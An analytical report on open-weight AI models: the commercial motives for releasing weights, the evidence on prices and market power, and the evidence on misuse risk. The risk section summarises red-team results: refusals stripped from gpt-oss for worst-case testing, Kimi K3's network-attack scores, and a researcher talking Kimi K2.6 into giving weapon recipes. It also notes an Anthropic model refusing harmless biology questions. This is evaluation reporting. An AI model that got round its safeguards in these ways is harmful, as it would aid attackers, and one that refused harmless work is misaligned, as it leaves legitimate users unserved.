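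Suppose the cloud company trains an equally good model and publishes the weights. An assistant now costs $1,000 a month, and 40,000 shops want one. If all of them rent from the cloud company, its annual profit rises from $36 million to $144 million. Keeping the model up to date costs $100 million a year, so the company is $8 million a year better off by giving it away.

But anyone can host the model, so rival cloud companies might win half of the 30,000 new shops. The company would then make $90 million a year, spend $100 million on the model, and be $46 million worse off than if it had done nothing. The strategy suits a company that already has a large share of the market for the complement, while smaller companies would rather let someone else pay for the model.

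### Cloud companies and Nvidia

Microsoft has described its interest in similar terms. In July 2023 it supported the release of Meta's Llama 2, although a free model might reduce the value of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily. In a press report that the NTIA quotes, a spokesperson said that giving developers a choice of models would help extend Microsoft's position as the "go-to cloud platform for AI work". The same reasoning probably applies to Amazon, which rents out more computing than anyone else and published the weights of Ergo in December 2026.

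Nvidia sells chips to both model developers and cloud companies, so it would benefit from cheaper models and cheaper cloud computing. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), the investor Jed Ellerbroek estimated that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several of Nvidia's biggest customers are also developing their own chips. Ellerbroek thought Nvidia was trying to gain customers by increasing competition among model developers and cloud companies. He expected that as their prices fall, "more value will accrue to the semiconductor layer".

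Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a more public-spirited reason, that open weights widen access to AI and spread leadership in it across many institutions. Both reasons may be sincere. Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and in August 2026 it announced a $6 billion deal with the coding start-up Poolside to support open AI in the United States, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). But it also backs OpenAI and Anthropic, and it gains whenever more people run open or closed models on its chips.

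### Meta

Meta's main business is advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter of 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Cheap models are less directly linked to advertising than to cloud computing, but they might help people make more posts and businesses make more adverts. Outside developers may also find ways to run an open-weight model more cheaply, which would cut Meta's own costs. Releasing the weights also makes Meta less likely to have to rely on a rival's closed model.

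Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a July 2024 letter that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also pointed out that Meta, unlike closed developers, did not rely on selling access to models, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue.

His August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, is more about power. He called the belief that AI is safe only in very few hands "inherently problematic". PPC Land counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the essay and none of the word "advertising". The essay can still be sincere, but it leaves out the advertising business that pays for Meta's models.

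The commercial explanation was also weaker by then, because Meta had begun charging for access to its Muse Spark models. If Meta publishes the weights of a model it also sells, it lowers the price of its own product. Spolsky mocked the hardware company Sun for a similar mistake. Sun promoted the programming language Java, which let software run on any make of computer and so made Sun's machines easier to replace.

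### Chinese developers

People disagree about why Chinese developers publish so many of their best models. Alibaba rents out cloud computing, so the complement strategy could explain why it publishes its Qwen models. The strategy is a poor explanation for Moonshot, which sells access to Kimi and requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with the company. A company that only wanted models to be as cheap as possible would let every host compete freely.

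Moonshot's weights may work more like an advertisement. A European bank that would never send its data to a company in Beijing can still test Kimi on its own computers. Publishing good models also helps a little-known company recruit staff, and some people who try the models will pay for the developer's own service. The motive may also be political. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan says open models could become global standards, and the Chinese government may well want those standards to be Chinese. These explanations are compatible, and the releases would look much the same under any of them.

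### What happens to companies that sell access

In the example of the online shops, the closed developer loses all of the $120 million a year it had been taking in. It has to recover the cost of training from its customers, whereas the cloud company recovers the cost by renting out computers. The closed developer could therefore lose this business even if it were the more efficient of the two.

A company that sells its model can survive competition from free ones by staying far enough ahead that some customers will pay extra, or by selling a complementary product. Google has advertising and a cloud business to fall back on. Anthropic has much less, so it has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to worry about free models.

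Giving models away resembles predatory pricing, in which a rich company sells below cost until its rivals fail and then raises its prices. Published weights make it harder to raise prices later, because customers can keep using the free model and other hosts can keep selling access to it. But once its competitors are gone, the company could stop publishing new versions or charge more for the computing that everyone still needs.

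### Openness that strengthens the strong

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a broader criticism in *Open (For Business)* in 2023, and returned to the subject in *Nature* in 2024. In a passage that the NTIA quotes, they recall that some technology companies at first fought open-source software as a threat to their products, but more recently embraced it because it let them "entrench dominance by setting standards of development" while outside contributors worked for free. The NTIA thought the same could happen with AI.

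Google and Facebook may have set a precedent with TensorFlow and PyTorch, the free toolkits that many programmers use to build models. Alex Engler argued in 2021 that giving them away might have further entrenched both companies. Releasing weights probably locks users in less, because a business can replace one model with another after some testing, while a programmer who has spent years with one toolkit won't readily learn another.

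The three researchers argue more convincingly that the cost of training and running large models is a significant barrier to using even the most open AI systems. In the example, all 40,000 shops rent computers, and the cloud company's profit from them quadruples. If three companies own most of the computers, free models could make those companies more powerful.

Supporters of open weights can reply that the shops benefit regardless of motive. The 10,000 that already had assistants now pay half as much, and another 30,000 can afford one for the first time. Start-ups would be safer too, since an established company selling a closed model could cut off a start-up that threatened it, as the NTIA noted.

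Both sides can be right, because free models can increase competition among shops and start-ups while also enriching the companies that own the computers. A company's motives matter more for how long it keeps releasing free models, because one that publishes weights to sell something else may stop when that is no longer profitable.

### Khan's warning and Meta's record

In 2024, Khan warned start-ups about an "open-first, closed-later" strategy, in which a company starts open and closes once it dominates the market. Her example was Facebook. The FTC alleged in a lawsuit that Meta had let outside developers build apps that worked with Facebook and later restricted the ones that challenged it.

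Meta's record with AI models at first seems to follow this pattern. A year after his letter praising open source, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune reported in July 2025. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept its weights private.

Meta then changed course again. On 10 August 2026 it published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer, which Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* called "a return of sorts" after a period of closed releases. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion weights (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Two powerful Apple desktop computers can run it, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Muse Spark customers had waited about six months for a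 version they could download.

Khan's account also assumes that the company is in a strong position when it closes its models, but Meta was in a weaker one. It had formed an expensive new AI team in 2025 to catch up, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). By 2026, Chinese companies led in open-weight models. Meta may have closed its models because it hoped to earn money from them, or because of the safety risks that Zuckerberg mentioned in 2025.

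Meta allegedly cut off developers on Facebook, but it could not do the same with Llama because developers held their own copies. They lost the prospect of a better Llama, which matters when models go out of date within months, but they could move to a Chinese model.

Meta never dominated the market for models, so its record is weak evidence for the full strategy. It does show that a company can reverse its policy on openness twice in little more than a year, and that businesses relying on its next model have no say. Zuckerberg has since promised that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This could restrain him, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether Meta had withheld a model for safety or for profit.

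### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia is trying to buy Hugging Face, where 18 million developers and other users share more than 3 million models, although the complement strategy does not require a company to own the place where people find free models. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion would pay for shares to keep employees at the company.

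Huang promised in the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. Critics worry about subtler favouritism, such as Nvidia making models on the site run fastest on its own hardware, a possibility social media users pointed out in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Rival chip designers also use Hugging Face to test and improve their products, and may not want to depend on a site their main competitor owns.

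Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told Axios that Nvidia would also see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press reported it. Nvidia could use that knowledge, which its rivals would not yet have, to prepare its products for the next popular kind of model.

Nvidia has good reason to keep its promise, because developers could leave if the site began to favour Nvidia's chips. Other sites can also distribute the same weights where licences allow. But moving 18 million people is much harder than copying files, and small advantages for Nvidia might not be enough to make them leave.

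The deal has a precedent in Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which designs technology that many chip companies use. Khan's FTC sued to block that purchase because it would have given Nvidia control over technology its competitors needed. Rival chip companies rely less on Hugging Face than on Arm, since they can design chips without it, but they need developers to be able to run popular models on their chips.

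In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department had begun asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, citing two people familiar with the matter. Officials reportedly wanted to know whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", how it might use the site to harm rivals or gain leverage, and who Hugging Face's competitors were (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

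The questions come during a longer investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials have looked into whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology it had licensed. If so, that would be a reason to doubt that Nvidia would run Hugging Face neutrally. But an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and the department routinely asks companies about proposed mergers.

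The Trump administration may be reluctant to block a deal that Nvidia presents as part of its support for open-weight models, because the administration values that support. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board announced his reinstatement 11 days later. President Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened in the decision, partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Reuters had found no sign, however, that Trump was involved in the Justice Department's investigation.

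The Indian Express expected European regulators to be harder to satisfy. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that France's competition authority had already expressed concern in 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. On 4 December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still hoped to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval.

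## Whether open weights have weakened market power: the evidence

Companies that publish weights for selfish reasons may still benefit their customers, and by late 2026 there was enough data on prices and usage to check whether customers had benefited. Supporters of the competition case claim that open weights lower prices, help new firms enter downstream markets, and reduce the power of the largest firms. The evidence for lower prices is strong, at least for customers who switch to open-weight models. The evidence that open weights help new firms is thinner, and the evidence that they reduce the largest firms' power is weak.

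Most of the public data come from two companies that route software developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one account and can send each request to the cheapest or fastest host, as *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains. OpenRouter also ranks models by the number of tokens they process. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway.

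### Price gaps between similar models

Frank Nagle, chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied OpenRouter's data in a 2025 working paper, "The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy". They found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, so the same amount of text cost six times as much on average from closed models as from open ones. Nagle summarises the results in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

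That average exaggerates the price gap between equally good models, because closed models tend to be better, but the gap is still large between similar models. MIT Sloan reports from the same study that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found open models 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence.

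The largest figure for the price gap comes from a seven-month congressional investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published their report on 20 November. According to Uren's (2026) summary for the website Lawfare, they found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. This is the widest gap, so most buyers should expect a smaller one.

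Prices per token can also overstate what a buyer saves. In AISI's comparison, a completed task cost about two and a half times as much with the closed model as with the open-weight one. Uren notes that the committees did not assess the cost of running a model privately, either. A company that rents its own server for $10,000 a month instead of paying a host $1 per million tokens saves money only if it processes more than 10 billion tokens a month.

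Rivalry among hosts seems to push prices down. *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that more than 40 hosts were selling DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter around the end of November. Customers paid about one cent per million input tokens and 65 cents per million output tokens. The article attributes these prices to competition and heavy use of caching, which lets a host reuse work on text that the model has already read. Kimi K3's larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement, and most of its hosts charged $3 and $15 for the same amounts when its weights came out. The contrast fits the theory that prices fall when hosts don't need permission, but V4.1 Flash is probably also much cheaper to run.

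The House committees claim that state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses. If so, some of the prices on the developers' own services may not last. An independent host in Virginia has to cover its costs without such help, so its low price for an existing model doesn't depend on Chinese state support, although the supply of new models might.

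Many buyers have not switched to cheaper models. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving customers to the best-value models would cut average spending by more than 70% and save about $25 billion a year worldwide. Nagle told MIT Sloan that "most organizations don't need to be paying six times as much" for a small improvement in performance.

The estimate is uncertain because Nagle and Yue extrapolated it from data that covered only about 1% of the market, according to TFiR's *Enterprises Leave $24.8B on Table by Choosing Closed AI Models*. Benchmarks also miss things that buyers pay for, such as reliability and support. For example, a law firm that could save $5,000 a year by switching has little reason to spend $20,000 on testing a new model, but a comparison based only on prices and benchmark scores would count its decision not to switch as waste.

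### Did closed developers cut their prices?

If open weights restrain closed developers, customers who don't use open-weight models should benefit too. The best-known test is DeepSeek's publication of R1 in January 2025. Eleven days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model priced 63% below its predecessor, o1-mini. In June 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek published an improved R1, OpenAI cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80%.

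The timing suggests that DeepSeek may have influenced o3-mini's price, but R1 can't be why OpenAI developed the model, which it had announced in December 2024, before R1 came out. OpenAI attributed the o3 price cut to a more efficient way of running the model, and Google's closed Gemini models were competing for the same customers.

Anthropic did not follow with price cuts. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that customers paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $1.94 for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. Both models came out in the months after R1 and had very high usage. The investor Tunguz (2025) concluded from the same data that closed developers did not need to compete on price because they had "won the segment that pays".

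*State of AI* also suggests why a closed developer might not cut its prices. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. If that held for a single developer, a 10% price cut would reduce its revenue by more than 9%. But the study compared different models, and better models usually cost more, which hides some of the effect of price. It doesn't show what would happen if one developer changed the price of one model.

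Vercel's figures for 2026 give little sign that open-weight models held down spending on closed ones. The open-weight share of tokens on its service rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). The average price of a token rose by almost 20% in May and was flat in June, even though open-weight tokens are cheap. Since open-weight models accounted for less than 4% of spending in June, customers must have been paying at least 40% or so more per closed token than in April, probably because they had moved to more expensive models. The average price fell in July, as the open-weight share rose further.

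To show that open weights caused closed developers to cut prices, researchers would need to compare closed models that faced a new open-weight rival with similar ones that did not. They would also have to separate the effect of open weights from the effects of cheaper chips, better software and competition between closed developers. Without such a study, the evidence supports only the conclusion that open weights have greatly lowered prices for the customers who use them and may have lowered prices for others.

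### Usage and spending

Usage of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026. The latest OpenRouter figures come from Tunguz, who counted only tokens he could assign to a named model, and from Uren, who used the House committees' figure for requests from the United States. The open-weight models behind the US figure were mostly Chinese. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports Vercel's August figure, a single-day record.

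| Period | Service | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study by Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter | About 20% |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% |
| August 2026, US requests only | OpenRouter | 60% |
| 22 August 2026 | Vercel | 62% |

Spending shifted much more slowly. Vercel reported in August that the open-weight share of spending on its service had more than doubled in July, but only to 8.6%. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth. Until then, Vercel noted, cheap open-weight models had been gaining volume but not revenue.

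*State of AI* gives a plausible reason for the difference. Customers tended to use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large amounts of less valuable work. A retailer might have an open-weight model label a million product photos and pay for Claude to fix its checkout software. It might then spend more on Claude even though the open-weight model would process most of its tokens.

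Vercel described the demand for Kimi K3 as new because usage of older Kimi models fell only slightly when K3 arrived. That shows customers weren't just replacing one Kimi model with another, but not whether they had moved work from closed models or found new uses for AI. Only the first would take business from closed developers.

### Why router data can mislead

OpenRouter's figures can understate the use of open-weight models because they omit companies that run models on their own servers or buy from a host directly. The House committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, likewise says nobody has a complete count of open-model use because people can run the models anywhere. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one download can serve millions of customers or sit unused on a laptop.

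The same figures can also overstate open-weight models' share of the market. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so its users are probably keener than most to shop around. A bank with a large OpenAI contract doesn't need it, and neither do people who use the ChatGPT app. Spending through OpenRouter is also small. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that it earns $140 million a year from a fee of about 5%, which implies that customers spend roughly $2.8 billion a year on models through it. Sacra also estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60% as customers choose cheaper models, so token use can grow much faster than spending.

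Some widely repeated claims ignore these limits. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, wrote that Chinese models grew from 1% to 30% of "global AI workloads" between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives almost the same figures, but as shares of tokens on OpenRouter, with 30% as the peak. If Fedasiuk's figures come from the same source, they cover only one service and are weak evidence of global use.

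Totals can be misleading too. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times published OpenRouter figures for the week of 5–11 October, in which Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens and American ones 18.97 trillion (Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). But all models together processed 172 trillion, so the two national totals leave out almost 40% of the tokens. They probably cover only the most popular models, and the true ratio could be quite different from the 4.5 to 1 in these figures.

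### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere gained

The House committees used three American companies as case studies. All three said they pick models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and found Chinese open-weight models competitive on each. They used the Chinese models for customer support, coding and inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

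Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). Airbnb told House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). Neither Airbnb nor the food-delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so both could use the models without giving the original developer any say over prices or service.

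Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, gained the most. It built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and marketed the result in March 2026 as comparable to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Those two companies supply models to Cursor's users and also sell competing coding tools. Composer 2 let Anysphere offer customers a model that neither company controlled. Anysphere also avoided paying to train a large model from scratch, the expense that Khan had hoped open weights would spare start-ups.

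The chairmen of the two committees accepted this reason for using Chinese models, even though they consider the models a danger. In a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee quoted in July, they wrote that companies may want "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". They were arguing for more scrutiny of such models, so they had no motive to exaggerate the benefits.

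### Have open weights helped new firms?

Airbnb and DoorDash were already large companies, so their savings show that open weights can cut an established firm's costs, not that they help new firms enter. Anysphere is better evidence of entry, because an open-weight model may have helped the start-up compete with the big developers. But one of those developers, SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought Anysphere in August at a valuation of $60 billion. The House committees reported that Cursor now plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

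Broader evidence points to entry among the companies that make, adapt and host models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found rapid growth in the number of models, developers and hosts, which it attributed to open-source entrants. It also found that the leading models changed frequently and that no model was best for every use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025, and identified a new group of intermediaries who compress open models to run on cheaper hardware or adapt them for particular purposes.

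There is less evidence about downstream markets. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, but notes that there are few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models. Most GitHub projects never become businesses. Some of those that do could have started with a closed model, as the dental start-up could have, and might have found it more convenient.

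A better test would compare similar markets before and after a good open-weight model became available for the relevant task. Suppose 40 companies sold software for drafting insurance appeals before such a release and 70 did a year later. Closed models released that year could also explain some of the increase, so researchers would need to know how many of the 30 newcomers depended on open weights and whether they survived. Open weights have probably helped some firms enter, especially where closed models are too expensive or customers cannot send data outside their organization, but nobody can yet say how many.

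### Have the largest firms lost power?

Closed developers have lost a lot of volume, but they still collect most of the money. On Vercel's service, total spending grew by 27% in June 2026, and closed models took more than 96% of June's total. Even if closed models had taken all of May's spending, spending on them would have grown by at least about 22% in June, while open-weight models took a larger share of the tokens. Vercel's customers are not the whole market, but Cloutier and colleagues also describe rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue, driven by coding.

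Closed developers' rising revenue is hard to reconcile with the claim that free models have already taken away their power to charge high prices. Open-weight competitors may still have restrained them, since they might otherwise have grown faster or charged more. The jump in open-weight spending in July is the best sign that closed developers could lose that power. Kimi K3 cost much more than earlier open-weight models, so some of that money went to a new competitor instead of staying with customers.

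The gap in quality helps closed developers keep their prices up. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so this 18-point gap isn't comparable with the three-point gap in October. Customers with difficult work still had a good reason to pay for the best closed model. The NTIA had predicted roughly this when it doubted that open weights would have much effect on the most advanced developers.

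Usage of open-weight models is becoming concentrated. In one week in late November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than the next nine models combined, according to DonanımHaber. DeepSeek can't raise prices as easily as a closed developer could, because dozens of other hosts sell the same model. But if DeepSeek stopped publishing new versions, it would matter a great deal to those hosts and their customers.

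Open weights have done least to reduce the power of companies at the bottom of the AI stack. As in the online shops example, a free model can even raise a cloud company's profits. Airbnb's Qwen models run on a service provider's servers, and most companies that host models have to rent or buy the same scarce chips.

Developers of open-weight models depend on those chips too. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware attributes this partly to tighter US rules on renting them. DeepSeek is trying to move from Nvidia's chips and its CUDA programming software to Huawei's. If it succeeds, Nvidia will have a stronger competitor in China, but export controls will be a major reason. Publishing weights makes it easier for outsiders to adapt a model to another company's chips, but doesn't increase the supply of chips.

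## How much danger open weights add: the evidence

Danger is harder to measure than prices or usage because researchers cannot safely stage real attacks. Instead, they test what a model can do by itself (ability), compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet (uplift), and collect reports of actual misuse. Most published studies measure ability, but a model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

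### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it, and whether it would then be more dangerous than what people could already get elsewhere. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew machine learning well and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, and trained it further on biology and on hacking exercises.

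They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most help an attacker might get by tricking the closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to make a known biological threat.

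The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The modified gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance them.

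The hacking results were weaker. Extra training improved the model's score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it below o3. In five simulated networks, every model failed unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands, and more training on hacking did little to fix these.

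OpenAI acknowledged a flaw in the comparison. It gave the extra training only to its own model, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the others and overstated gpt-oss's small lead. The tests also mostly used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous steps, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Outsiders can't check the modified model because the company, sensibly, kept it private. Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

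OpenAI also warned developers to consider a model's total danger as well as the danger it adds beyond existing models. Otherwise a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level. gpt-oss looked acceptable partly because models such as Kimi K2 were already public, and the next developer could use gpt-oss to justify its own release in the same way.

### Novices in the laboratory

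*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps people do laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers preregistered the design, and independent judges assessed the results.

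Four of the people with models (about 5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). In one task, growing cells, 69% of those with models succeeded and 55% of those without, a difference just small enough that chance could explain it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

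People who favour open weights can fairly cite this as evidence that language models had not turned beginners into virologists by the middle of 2025. It is weaker evidence that the effect was small, because so few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The participants also used models that are now more than a year old, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, is almost certainly more capable than any of them. Repeating the trial with current models would probably do more than any other study to settle the argument about biological misuse.

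Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they studied work done at a computer. In a February 2026 paper, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, they asked whether models help novices more than the internet does. On biology problems that needed no laboratory, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because a novice can copy a correct answer from a screen but has to learn by practice how to keep cells alive. An attacker would need to do both, so the laboratory result is the better guide to how many novices could succeed.

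Neither study compares open-weight with closed models. Both measure what language models add for people who already have internet access. Publishing the weights could add less than that, or more if it also removes safeguards that would have stopped a dangerous user.

### British and American tests of Chinese models

Government institutes have concentrated on hacking ability, which they can measure more directly. The UK's AISI works with an American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

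In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking ability. It was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

One test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used before. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

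The other test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, whereas the best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

These figures understate how useful K3 would be to a criminal compared with a closed model. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might well prefer a weaker model that doesn't block the work to a stronger one that often does.

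The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was available at the time, and they based their overall estimate of its ability on ExploitBench alone. As in AISI's earlier tests, the simulated network had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular later ran K3 on its own machines. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks and particular skill at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

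The assessment was also out of date within months. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, even though the company had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. A developer's own figure is weaker evidence than an independent one and may use a different scale. But if the two scores are even roughly comparable, the open-weight model now available is far better at this work than the one the institutes tested.

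Open-weight models can also make each attempt much cheaper. AISI calculated that a full-length run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, so the saving matters most to criminals looking for easy targets, who could try about 70 networks with it for the price of one attempt with Opus.

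### How often models refuse

A capable model is less dangerous if it refuses dangerous requests, and in biology the best closed models refuse far more often than open-weight ones. SecureBio tests this with BioTIER, a set of 542 questions by PhD-level experts that range from harmless biology to the few topics SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, the least cautious refused fewer than a tenth, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison, although GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

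For an open-weight model, such figures describe only the version the developer published, before anyone removes its refusals. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without altering its weights. Within a week, its researcher had talked the model into giving bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons, CBS News reports. The same kind of trick can work on closed models, and the report doesn't establish whether the recipes would have worked. Mindgard told Moonshot what it had found but had received no reply.

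In late October 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship and a closed model. One version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the filters on, the model had refused throughout. An open-weight developer could also have made this repair before release, but it couldn't have relied on the filters while making it.

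Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. SecureBio now repeats its test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A biology teacher using that model in October would often have been refused help with harmless material. Anthropic could loosen or tighten the safeguards after release, but until it loosened them, an open-weight model would have served the teacher better.

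### Recorded misuse

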